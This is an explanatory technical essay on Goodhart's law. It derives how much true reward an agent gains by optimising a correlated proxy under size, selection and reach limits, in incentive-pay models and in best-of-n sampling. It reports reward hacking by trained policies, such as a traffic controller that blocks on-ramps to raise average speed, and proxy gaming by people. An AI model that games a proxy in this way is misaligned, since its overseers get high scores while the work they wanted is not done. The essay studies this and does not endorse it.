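# How much true reward an agent gains by optimising a correlated proxy, and which proxies it adopts

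## Proxy reward, true reward and the limits on what an agent can change

A proxy reward, P, is a quantity that an agent optimises in place of the true reward, R, which is what its designers want to increase. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as it chooses actions that affect the proxy. For example, a school wants its pupils to know things and uses exam scores as a proxy. OpenAI wants its language models to give helpful and accurate answers, but people have to check such answers carefully, so it trains a second model to predict human preferences and uses the predictions as the proxy.

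For any such pair, we can ask how much of the achievable true reward the agent gets by optimising P. We can also ask how the causal links between actions, intermediate variables and reward determine which proxies stay useful and which ones an agent adopts.

Goodhart's law is the best-known warning on the subject. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. In a reprinted 1976 essay, the psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) gives the example of Soviet factories, where total weight and number of items were useful indices of output until planners turned them into targets. Nail factories then made the largest nails when the target was weight and the smallest when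 it was the number of items. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four kinds. The adage doesn't specify how much true reward a factory loses, or whether it loses any, because that depends on what the factory can change.

### Correlation under a base policy

A policy is a rule that specifies, for each situation, the action an agent takes or the probability of each possible action. The base policy is the policy from which optimisation starts, such as a pupil's ordinary habits or a language model's behaviour before anyone optimises the model against a reward.

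Designers usually pick a proxy because it rises and falls with the true reward under behaviour they already know. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a definition. They take the situations and actions that the base policy produces, weight each by how often it occurs, and compute the Pearson correlation between the two rewards:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{P-\bar{P}}{\sigma_P}\cdot\frac{R-\bar{R}}{\sigma_R}\right]$$

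The bars mark averages under the base policy, and σ is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. An r of 1 means that P and R lie on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means that they have no linear relation. Laidlaw and colleagues count P as a proxy only if r is above zero. Without that condition, P = −R would qualify, even though maximising it obviously lowers R.

The subscript on the average matters because a correlation depends on the distribution of situations. The same two reward functions can have a high correlation under one distribution and a negative one under another. Situations that the base policy never produces have no weight in r, so P and R can differ there by any amount. One of the simulations in *Correlated Proxies* has a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and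 the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy that optimises average speed learns to block the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the original correlation contained almost no information about what happens when they do.

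A change in the correlation does not always mean a loss of true reward, however. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a proxy equal to the true reward plus an error, with both normally distributed, and keeps only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold m. As m rises, the correlation among the remaining options falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m, because options just above a high threshold have almost identical proxy scores, which leaves little variation for the true reward to follow. If the true reward varies more than the error, its average among these options nevertheless keeps growing. With a variance of 4 for the true reward and 1 for an independent error, that average approaches 0.8m. It is therefore better to measure the true reward gained, since the correlation alone would suggest that the proxy had failed even though each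 increase in m still raised the average true reward.

### Size, selection and reach

How much an agent can gain depends on what it is free to do, and the limits on it come in different forms.

A size limit caps how far the agent can move variables or shift its behaviour. For example, a shop manager might be allowed to change any price by at most 5 per cent. For language models, engineers often measure the size of a shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new distribution of answers matches the old one and is expressed here in units called nats. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

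A selection limit caps how many options the agent can compare before it chooses. If an employer has time to test only eight applicants and hires the one with the highest score, the hire can be no better than the best of those eight. In best-of-n sampling, the equivalent for a language model, the model produces n answers and the operator keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Moving far from the base policy this way takes many samples. On OpenAI's figures, the operator would have to compare around 60,000 answers to shift behaviour by the same 10 nats.

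A reach limit restricts which variables the agent can act on. A tenant, for example, can turn down the thermostat but cannot replace the boiler. In the traffic simulation, the policy controls only the self-driving cars. Unlike relaxing a size limit, relaxing a reach limit can give the agent a new way to raise the proxy, even if every permitted change stays small.

All these kinds of limit can constrain an agent at once. The tenant may also refuse to let the flat fall below 17 degrees, and may have the patience to try only four thermostat schedules.

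### The fraction captured

Let $V_{\text{base}}$ be the average true reward under the base policy. Let $V_P$ be the average true reward after the agent has optimised P under some limit, and $V_R$ the average true reward after it has optimised R under the same limit. The fraction captured is

$$f = \frac{V_P - V_{\text{base}}}{V_R - V_{\text{base}}}$$

Every quantity in the formula is an amount of true reward, so the formula does not include the proxy score. The denominator must be positive, so f is undefined when even optimising R would bring no improvement, either because the limit is too tight or because the base policy is already too good.

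Suppose the base policy yields 50 units of true reward and optimising R within the limit yields 60. If optimising P also yields 60, then f = 1 and no true reward is lost by using the proxy. This happens if the best permitted policy by P is also the best by R, which is true when P = 2R + 5 and can be true when P differs badly from R only for policies outside the limit. If optimising P yields 56, then f = 0.6, and the agent has obtained six tenths of the available gain. A result of 50 gives f = 0, though the agent's behaviour may have changed a great deal, with improvements in some situations and equal losses in others. At 45, f is −0.5, and the designers would have done better to leave the base policy alone. Laidlaw and colleagues define this outcome as reward hacking.

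Negative values can be very large. For four simulated tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues report the median true reward over five training runs for the base policy, a policy trained on the proxy and a policy trained on the true reward. Neither kind of training penalised departures from the base policy. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on P | Trained on R | f |
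|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | −41 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | −1.8 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | −18 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | −1.3 |

In the traffic row, the proxy-trained policy lost 55.10 and the attainable gain was 1.35, which gives a ratio of −41. The ratio is this large partly because the denominator is small, since human-like driving was already close to the best result that training on R achieved. It therefore does not mean that the traffic proxy was twenty times worse than the pandemic proxy in absolute terms.

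Values of f above 1 are possible only when the agent trained on R fails to find the best policy for R within the limit, since no other permitted policy can have more true reward. This happened with the tomato-watering robot. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained it on the proxy with a penalty for departing from the base policy, and it reached a true reward of 9.17, against 8.54 for training on R itself. The ratio of the gains is 1.24. Training on R carried no such penalty, so that run could also have reached the better policy, and the shortfall must come from the training process.

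That ratio also has a different kind of denominator, since one run had a penalty and the other did not. Some comparisons divide the proxy's gain by the largest gain possible without a limit. In the example with 50, 56 and 60, suppose an agent without limits could raise true reward to 90. The proxy's gain of 6 is then 0.15 of the unlimited gain, compared with 0.6 of the limited one, and even a perfect proxy would score only 0.25. With exact optimisation, the unlimited ratio equals f multiplied by the limited gain from R and divided by the unlimited gain from R. It therefore has the same sign as f and is at least as close to zero, but it depends on the tightness of the limit as well as the quality of the proxy. If R has no upper bound, the ratio is zero for every proxy with a finite gain. In what follows, f uses the same limit in the numerator and denominator unless the text names the unlimited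 denominator.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses another scale, on which the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. A fairly high score on this scale can still be a loss relative to the base policy. For example, if the base policy scores 0.7, a policy that scores 0.6 has an f of −1/3.

### Observing a variable and setting it

Neither r nor the list of limits is enough to predict what happens when the agent changes something. A correlation comes from observing the base policy, and Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that a distribution contains no information about how it would change under new external conditions. In his example, the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases doesn't show whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Predicting the effect of a change requires assumptions about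 what causes what.

A causal graph represents those assumptions. It has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, so an arrow runs from disease to symptom but not back. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine it. On the graph, this means deleting the arrows into that variable and, as *Causality, mediation and time* explains, leaving everything else unchanged. Pearl's notation for setting X to the value x is do(X = x).

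The difference from observation is plain in the case of a garden sprinkler, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses. Whether the sprinkler is on depends on the season, so someone who finds it running learns something about the time of year. Someone who switches it on learns nothing about the season. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) has the same contrast in its barest numerical form. A hidden variable U equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and X and Y both copy it. Take p = 0.3. Whenever an observer sees X = 1, Y is certain to be 1:

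$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 1, \qquad \Pr(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.3$$

Setting X to 1 cuts its link with U and does not change Y, even though X and Y were perfectly correlated under the original conditions. A teaching dialogue from Lancaster University gives a more everyday example, in which policy-makers try to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings, but couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

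Selection and intervention therefore require different information. When an employer picks from existing applicants, the observed relation between test score and ability applies, though perhaps less reliably at the extremes. But an applicant who works directly on the test score may end up with a combination of score and ability that no one in the original pool had.

### The pupil and the exam

A small example has both the good and the bad route to a proxy. A pupil chooses an amount of study, S, and an amount of effort on test tricks, C, such as memorising likely questions or learning how the examiners award marks. The school cares about knowledge, K, and sees only the exam score, E:

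$$K = S, \qquad E = S + C$$

K is the true reward and E is the proxy. S and C are measured in the exam points they add, so a unit of either raises the score equally, but only study adds knowledge. The causal graph has three arrows, from S to K, from S to E, and from C to E. There is no arrow between K and E, which move together because study affects both.

The example simplifies a real pattern. Campbell describes a programme in Texarkana in which outside contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to each child's gain in test scores. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. Campbell thinks achievement tests may be good indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but lose this value once scores become the goal. In the example, normal teaching is the base policy, and r depends on how the students in a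 class differ. It is close to 1 if they all use tricks to about the same extent, because differences in score then come almost entirely from study, and it may be close to zero if they all study nearly the same amount and only the tricks vary. The equations for K and E are the same in both cases.

Intervening on S changes both knowledge and score, while intervening on C changes only the score. A pupil who broke into the school's records and altered the mark would set E directly, which deletes both arrows into E and leaves K unchanged. An ordinary pupil cannot do this, which is a reach limit. If the exam were new and had no past papers, the pupil could not change C either, which would be another reach limit. The size limit is the total amount by which the pupil can shift S and C away from habit, given the hours in a week. Under a selection limit, the pupil cannot adjust S and C freely but chooses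 from a handful of ready-made study plans, each with its own mixture of the two, and follows the one they expect to give the highest score.

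## When the fraction of true reward gained equals the correlation

In the exam example, how much knowledge a pupil gains by chasing the score depends on how far they can change study, S, and test tricks, C. Under one kind of limit on these changes, the fraction of the available knowledge they gain, f, equals the correlation r, but under other limits the same pupil on the same exam can gain almost none of it or all of it.

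### An equal limit in every direction

Let x be the list of changes that an agent makes to its variables, measured from the base policy, and suppose that both rewards are linear in these changes:

$$R = u\cdot x, \qquad P = v\cdot x$$

The vector u lists how much true reward one unit of each change adds, and v lists the same for proxy reward. The dot product multiplies each change by its entry in u or v and sums the results. The size limit L is the maximum length of x, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The derivation needs only elementary geometry and comes from no particular paper.

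For a fixed length, v·x is largest when x points in the same direction as v. An agent that optimises P therefore chooses x = Lv/|v|, where |v| is the length of v. Its gain in true reward is

$$u\cdot x = L\,\frac{u\cdot v}{|v|} = L\,|u|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between u and v. An agent that optimises R points x along u instead and gains L|u|. Dividing one gain by the other gives

$$f = \cos\theta$$

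So f is 1 when u and v point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. The cap L cancels because raising it increases both gains by the same factor.

For the pupil, u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Let S and C now stand for changes from the pupil's habits, with S² + C² ≤ 1. The pupil maximises the score by choosing S = C = 0.707, which adds 1.41 points to the score and 0.707 to knowledge. A pupil who cared only about knowledge would choose S = 1 and C = 0, adding 1 to both. A school that looked only at scores would therefore prefer the first pupil, who learned less. The first pupil gains 0.707 of the knowledge the second gains, so f = 0.707.

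A reader's comment on *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post about how to model Goodhart's law, describes the reverse case, in which the proxy leaves out something valuable instead of including something worthless. The true reward is x + y, but y is hard to measure, so the agent maximises x alone on a circle around the origin. It again gets 0.707 of the best possible value, because the angle between the proxy and the true reward is 45 degrees, as it was for the pupil.

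The formula also assumes that the limit is centred on the base policy. Suppose instead that the agent can go anywhere within a distance of 1 from the origin, and starts on the edge of that region at x = 0.6, y = 0.8. Its true reward is 1.4, and the maximum is 1.414. If it maximises x, it ends at (1, 0) with a true reward of 1. It loses 0.4 when it could have gained at most 0.014, so f is about −28, even though the angle between the two rewards has not changed. The post argues that most real systems start near such an edge, since people quickly make any improvement that helps one goal without harming another.

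### Measuring changes in units of natural variation

Under the cap on S² + C², a one-point change in tricks counts the same as a one-point change in study. But if pupils hardly differ in their use of tricks, a one-point change in C would be very unusual. We can account for this by measuring each change in standard deviations under the base policy.

Suppose that across the class S has a standard deviation of 1 and C has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the two vary independently. The correlation between knowledge and score is then

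$$r = \frac{\text{Cov}(S,\,S+C)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_{S+C}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.01}} = 0.995$$

If the pupil can move a total of one standard deviation, the limit is S² + (C/0.1)² ≤ 1. The highest score now comes from S = 0.995 and C = 0.01, so f = 0.995, which equals r.

This is true in general, and the proof repeats the geometric argument in new units. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of variable i, and let zᵢ = xᵢ/σᵢ be the change measured in standard deviations. One unit of zᵢ adds σᵢuᵢ to the true reward and σᵢvᵢ to the proxy. If the cap is on the length of z, then f is the cosine of the angle between these rescaled weights:

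$$f = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 v_i^2}} = r$$

When the variables vary independently, the numerator is the covariance of R and P and the denominator is the product of the standard deviations of R and P, so the expression is the Pearson correlation, r. When the variables are not independent, the result still holds if the limit accounts for their covariance. With Σ as the covariance matrix, the limit is xᵀΣ⁻¹x ≤ L², under which a combination of changes counts as small if those changes often occur together. The same steps then give f = uᵀΣv/√(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv), which is again r.

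The equality fails if the pupil's freedom doesn't match the variation in the class. Let k be the furthest the pupil can move C, divided by the furthest they can move S. If the limit is still an oval, f = 1/√(1 + k²). Every row of the following table uses the same class, so r is always 0.995.

| k | What the pupil can do | f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot change C | 1 |
| 0.1 | Freedom matches natural variation | 0.995 |
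| 1 | Can change S and C equally | 0.707 |
| 10 | Can change C ten times as far as S | 0.100 |

A high correlation is therefore good evidence about f only if the things that varied little are also hard to change. The pupils may all have used tricks to the same small extent because tricks are difficult to learn, in which case k is small, or because nobody had given them a reason to try, in which case k could be large. The class data would be the same in both cases. Conversely, if everyone studies about equally and only tricks vary, with standard deviations of 0.1 for S and 1 for C, r is only 0.1. Yet a pupil who can change both equally still captures 0.707 of the true reward, and one without access to C captures all of it.

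Both rewards may also depend on events the agent cannot affect. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price. The business cycle affects both, so they may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the stock price also reflects long-run ones. A manager paid based on earnings has no reason to take the long-run actions.

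In an extreme version with invented numbers, R = x₁ + ε and P = x₂ + ε, where x₁ and x₂ each have a standard deviation of 1 and the shared shock ε has a standard deviation of 3. If all three are independent, r = 0.9. But the agent can raise P only through x₂, which adds nothing to R, so f = 0. Noise can also make r lower than f. If R = x₁ and P = x₁ plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 3, r is only 0.32, but f = 1 for an agent that can change only x₁. For f to equal r, the variation in both rewards has to come from things the agent can change.

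### Reweighting existing behaviour

An agent can also gain by doing some of the things it already does more often and others less often. Suppose that the base policy produces option i with probability pᵢ. The agent changes this to wᵢpᵢ, where the weights wᵢ average 1 under the base policy so that the new probabilities still sum to 1. The chi-squared divergence is the variance of these weights:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[(w-1)^2\right]$$

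A cap on the chi-squared divergence from the base policy limits how much the agent can raise the probability of rare options. For example, raising an option's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 gives it a weight of 5,000 and produces a divergence of about 2,500. An option that the base policy never produces keeps a probability of zero whatever its weight.

Let δ be the cap. Reweighting changes the average of P by the covariance between w and P, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, √δ·σ_P. The agent reaches this maximum when the weights follow P in a straight line:

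$$w_i - 1 = \sqrt{\delta}\;\frac{P_i - \bar P}{\sigma_P}$$

The gain in true reward is the covariance between these weights and R, which is √δ·r·σ_R. If the agent optimised R, its weights would follow R and the gain would be √δ·σ_R. Dividing the first gain by the second gives f = r. This derivation also comes from no single paper, but its first half is a standard result. It is the same geometric argument as before, since a Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two centred lists of values, weighted by how often each value occurs.

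Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, finds the same pattern in a common training method, in which an agent collects many attempts and learns to imitate the actions in the successful ones. He proves that this method exactly solves an optimisation problem with a cap on chi-squared divergence, whose size the data determine. In one example, an agent picks equally often between two levers that pay off with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. The levers appear in the successful attempts with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, so imitation raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. The divergence is 0.0001 and the levers' success rates have a standard deviation of 0.005, so the formula √δ·σ_R gives the same gain of 0.00005. The agent optimised the true reward, so f is 1, although it obtained only 1 per cent of the gain available without a cap.

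As an example where the proxy and the true reward differ, suppose the base policy produces three options equally often. Their true values are 10, 5 and 0, and their proxy values are 6, 2 and 4. The average true reward is 5 and the correlation r is 0.5.

| Cap on χ² | Probabilities after optimising P | Gain in R | Probabilities after optimising R | Gain in R | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.50, 0.17, 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
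| 2/3 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 3.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.79, 0, 0.21 | 2.89 | 0.79, 0.21, 0 | 3.94 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 5.00 | 1, 0, 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

Up to a cap of 2/3, f equals r. Beyond that, the straight-line rule fails because it would give the option with the lowest proxy value a negative probability. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (2026) treats the opposite problem, minimising an average under a chi-squared cap. There, too, the best change is proportional to the centred values. Where this would require negative probabilities, the solution removes some outcomes and applies the same rule to the rest. In the table, removing the option with the lowest P raises f, but with other values f could fall.

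The result also requires that the agent can achieve every reweighting. Russo points out that successful attempts differ from failed ones partly in what the agent did and partly in luck. A new policy can copy the actions but not the luck, just as a farmer cannot reproduce the weather behind the best harvests of the past decade. This problem does not arise in deterministic settings such as text generation, where the next state is the text so far plus the chosen word. For policies that can achieve only some reweightings, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on true reward rather than an equality.

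Other ways of limiting the shift produce other weights. Under a cap on KL divergence, the best weights grow exponentially with P, and in best-of-n sampling they depend on an option's rank by P, so f generally differs from r. But under a KL cap, f still equals r if P and R are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of the two has a normal distribution. A cap of κ nats then lets the agent raise the average of P by √(2κ) standard deviations, which raises the average of R by r√(2κ) of its own standard deviations. At 10 nats the average of P shifts by about 4.5 standard deviations, which is so far into the tail that I would not trust the assumption of normality without checking it.

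### Baker's model of incentive pay

An employer rarely caps a worker's effort. It sets the pay, and the worker decides how hard to work and on what. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, George Baker (1992) showed that contracts that base pay on something other than the employer's objective generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk.

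The simplest version of the model uses the same linear rewards. The worker chooses a list of efforts x at a personal cost of ½|x|². The employer receives R = u·x and pays a salary plus b for each unit of P = v·x. The worker increases each kind of effort until the extra pay equals the extra cost, which gives x = bv. Pay only moves money between the two of them, so their total surplus is the employer's benefit minus the cost of effort:

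$$b\,(u\cdot v) - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2|v|^2$$

This is largest when

$$b = \frac{u\cdot v}{|v|^2} = \frac{|u|}{|v|}\cos\theta$$

Gibbons calls the two parts of this formula scaling and alignment. The pay rate should be low if effort raises the measure much more than it raises the employer's benefit, or if the measure rewards the wrong mix of efforts. At the best pay rate, the surplus is ½|u|²cos²θ. If the employer could choose the efforts directly, it would set x = u and the surplus would be ½|u|², which economists call the first-best surplus. The contract therefore achieves a fraction cos²θ of the first-best surplus. Budde (2006) also derives this fraction in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*.

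Suppose the school pays the pupil b for each exam point. The pupil chooses S = C = b, which produces knowledge worth b at a cost of b². The surplus is largest at b = ½, where it is ¼. The first-best choice is S = 1 and C = 0, with a surplus of ½, so the best contract achieves half the first-best surplus. If the school paid the full value of 1 per point, the pupil would set both S and C to 1, and the cost of the effort would equal the value of the knowledge.

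The share is cos²θ rather than cos θ because the proxy causes two losses. The pupil's effort points in the wrong direction, which multiplies the gain by cos θ. The school knows this and lowers the pay rate, so the pupil's total effort has a length of 0.707 instead of 1, which multiplies the gain by cos θ again. If two pupils make the same total effort of 0.707, the one who optimises the score gains 0.5 in knowledge and the one who optimises knowledge gains 0.707. The ratio of these gains is 0.707, so f is still cos θ.

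Risk reduces the surplus further. If the measure contains noise with variance σ² and the worker has a risk aversion of a, Budde finds that the share becomes

$$\cos^2\theta \times \frac{1}{1 + a\sigma^2/|v|^2}$$

With a = 1 and σ² = 2, the pupil's contract would achieve only a quarter of the first-best surplus.

The angle also depends on the costs of effort. One of Budde's examples has the same weights as the pupil's, but each activity makes the other easier. Even someone who wanted only the true reward would then do one unit of the worthless activity for every two of the useful one, and the share rises from ½ to ¾. Budde concludes that an employer should compare the efforts a measure produces with the efforts the employer wants, since comparing the measure with the objective can be misleading. In the exam example, the share would be r², or 0.990, if the costs of changing S and C matched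 their natural variation.

Gibbons describes a firm that moved its windscreen installers from salaries to pay per windscreen. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted workers who did well under it. By contrast, Sears had trouble when it paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the commission in 1992. In the model, the best pay rate is zero only when the angle is 90 degrees, so abolishing the commission would be best only if the measure were useless. Sears also had a reason that is not in the model, which was that officials in California were preparing to close its repair business in the state.

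An agent may still have an incentive to optimise a proxy when its pay doesn't depend on it. Baker gives the example of a school system that sets standardised tests but doesn't pay teachers by the results, because doing so would lead them to teach to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, reply that teachers may teach to the test anyway if good scores make them look talented and lead to higher salaries later. The correlation between scores and knowledge in such a school would already reflect some teaching to the test.

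### When a proxy loses nothing

If the agent can choose the option with the highest P within its limit, f is 1 whenever that option also has the highest R. If several options tie for the highest P, all of them must have the highest R, since the agent might choose any of them. The order of the remaining options affects r but not the agent's choice. So the three options with true values of 10, 5 and 0 and proxy values of 6, 2 and 4 give f = 1 once the agent can choose freely, even though r is 0.5.

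The correlation can even be negative. With true values of 10, 9 and 0 and proxy values of 6, 0 and 5, r is −0.27 and f is 1. Changing the proxy values to 9, 10 and 0 raises r to 0.98, but the agent then chooses the option worth 9, and f falls to 0.73.

Whether the two rewards share a best option often depends on the shape of the limit. The pupil gained a fraction 0.707 of the true reward because more effort on tricks left less room for study. If study and tricks instead each had their own cap of 1, like the shop manager's prices, the pupil would set both S and C to 1. The tricks would still be useless, but they wouldn't displace any study, so f would be 1.

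When the number of spare hours is fixed, a small change in how the test is scored can move f from 0 to 1. Suppose that S + C can be at most 1 and neither can be negative. If an hour of tricks adds 1.01 points and an hour of study adds 1, a pupil who wants the highest score spends every hour on tricks, and f = 0. If an hour of tricks adds only 0.99 points, the pupil spends every hour on study, and f = 1. The correlation r is almost the same in both cases.

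A limit on the options an agent can reach can also make the same option best under both rewards. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the example of the Soviet nail factory, where the number of nails is a proxy for their economic value. The number of machines affects value only through the number of nails, so a manager who can change only the number of machines loses no value by maximising the nail count, as long as more nails are worth more. This need not hold if the manager can also change the mould to make smaller nails.

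## Choosing the best of several samples by proxy score

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n independent answers to the same question, and the operator keeps the one that scores highest with a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences). The language model itself stays the same. This method can compete with training. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, best-of-64 beat a version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because best-of-64 visited many more websites.

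Only the order of the scores matters, since doubling every score leaves the same answer on top. We can therefore describe an answer's score by its percentile, u, which is the share of the base policy's answers that score lower.

### How far the choice moves from the base policy

The chosen answer has a percentile below u only if all n answers do, and the probability of this is uⁿ. Its density at u is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, where a single answer would have a density of 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers:

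$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The second term appears because log u averages −1/n for the chosen answer. The divergence is 0.19 nats at n = 2, 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Doubling n always adds less than 0.7 nats. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was, because the ratio nuⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n.

The formula assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general it is an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model gives each of two answers half the time, best-of-16 almost always returns the better one. The divergence is then about log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

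### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose that P and R are jointly normal under the base policy, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Then

$$R = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where Z is a normal variable with an average of zero that is independent of P. Choosing by P gives no information about Z, so Z still averages zero for the chosen answer. Let mₙ be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The chosen answer has an average P of mₙ and therefore an average R of r·mₙ. Choosing by R would have given mₙ, so f = r at every n. With r = 0.8, the gains in standard deviations of R are as follows.

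| n | Choosing by P | Choosing by R | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | 3.24 | 0.8 |

Selecting by the proxy instead of the true reward lowers the gain in true reward by 0.35 standard deviations at n = 16 and by 0.65 at n = 1,000, although f is the same. With either score, the gain grows slowly, because mₙ grows roughly as √(2 log n). Increasing n from 16 to 1,000 less than doubles it. Best-of-n is still an efficient use of a given KL divergence. At 1.84 nats, the divergence for n = 16, no method could raise the average of P by more than √(2 × 1.84) = 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 achieves 92 per cent of that.

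The winning sample's proxy score overstates its true reward. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems that propose several changes to themselves, measure the effect of each and keep the one that measures best. If each measurement is the true effect plus an independent normal error, the expected true gain is the measured gain multiplied by h², the share of the variance in the measurements that comes from true differences. Animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. Here h² equals r², so at r = 0.8 and n = 16 the winner appears to be 2.21 standard deviations of R above average but is really 1.41 above.

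Accepting only changes that look like improvements can make the exaggeration worse. Suppose a change lowers performance by 2 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time, and in those cases the measurement will be too high by about 3 points on average.

### One bad option among a hundred

In the normal model, average true reward rises linearly with proxy score. A single exception can make this relationship fail at the highest proxy score. Suppose 99 of 100 options have proxy values from 1 to 99, each equal to the option's true value, and the last has a true value of 0 and a proxy value of 100.

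The true values run from 0 to 99 and the proxy values from 1 to 100, so each set has a variance of 833.25. The average product of the two values is 3,283.5, and the product of their averages is 49.5 × 50.5 = 2,499.75. The difference, 783.75, is the covariance, so the correlation is r = 783.75/833.25 = 0.94.

Now let the agent draw n options without replacement and take the one with the highest proxy value. The chance that the bad option is among them is n/100, and it then always wins and yields 0. Otherwise the agent gets the highest of n draws from the numbers 1 to 99, which averages 100n/(n + 1). The average true reward is therefore

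$$V_P = \left(1-\frac{n}{100}\right)\frac{100n}{n+1} = \frac{n(100-n)}{n+1}$$

An agent that chooses by true value gets the highest of n draws from the numbers 0 to 99, which averages

$$V_R = \frac{101n}{n+1} - 1$$

Subtracting the base average of 49.5 from both and dividing gives

$$f = \frac{(n-1)(49.5-n)/(n+1)}{50.5\,(n-1)/(n+1)} = \frac{49.5-n}{50.5}$$

| n | Chance of drawing the bad option | True reward, choosing by P | True reward, choosing by R | f |
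|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 65.3 | 66.3 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 10% | 81.8 | 90.8 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 50% | 49.0 | 98.0 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 99 | −1 |

Each extra draw lowers f by about 0.02 from the start, but the true reward rises until n = 9, where it reaches 81.9. From n = 50 onwards, the agent does worse than it would by picking an option at random. The bad option has a weight of one in a hundred in the correlation, but the agent chooses it with probability n/100.

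At n = 2, f equals r exactly. An option's chance of being chosen from a draw of two rises linearly with its rank, and in this example the ranks are the proxy values. Best-of-two therefore produces the same linear weights as a cap on chi-squared divergence.

OpenAI uses the same kind of counting to estimate the effect of best-of-n on real answers. It generates one large pool of answers and uses each answer's rank to calculate how often it would be the top-ranked answer across all possible subsets of size n. This avoids running the procedure again for every n.

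For a continuous range of scores, let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the formula

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

At n = 64, about half the weight lies above the 99th percentile. A reward model could therefore rank 99 per cent of answers perfectly and still select poor ones. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) has no more turning points than Q(u), so drawing more samples can lower the true reward only if Q falls somewhere.

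In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a stronger theorem, that V(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This is too general. Suppose that the only correct answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and those above the 99.9th. The chance of returning a correct answer is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so V(n) has two turning points. An operator who stopped at the first decline would stop at three answers. Stopping at the first decline is reliable if Q has only one peak.

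### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

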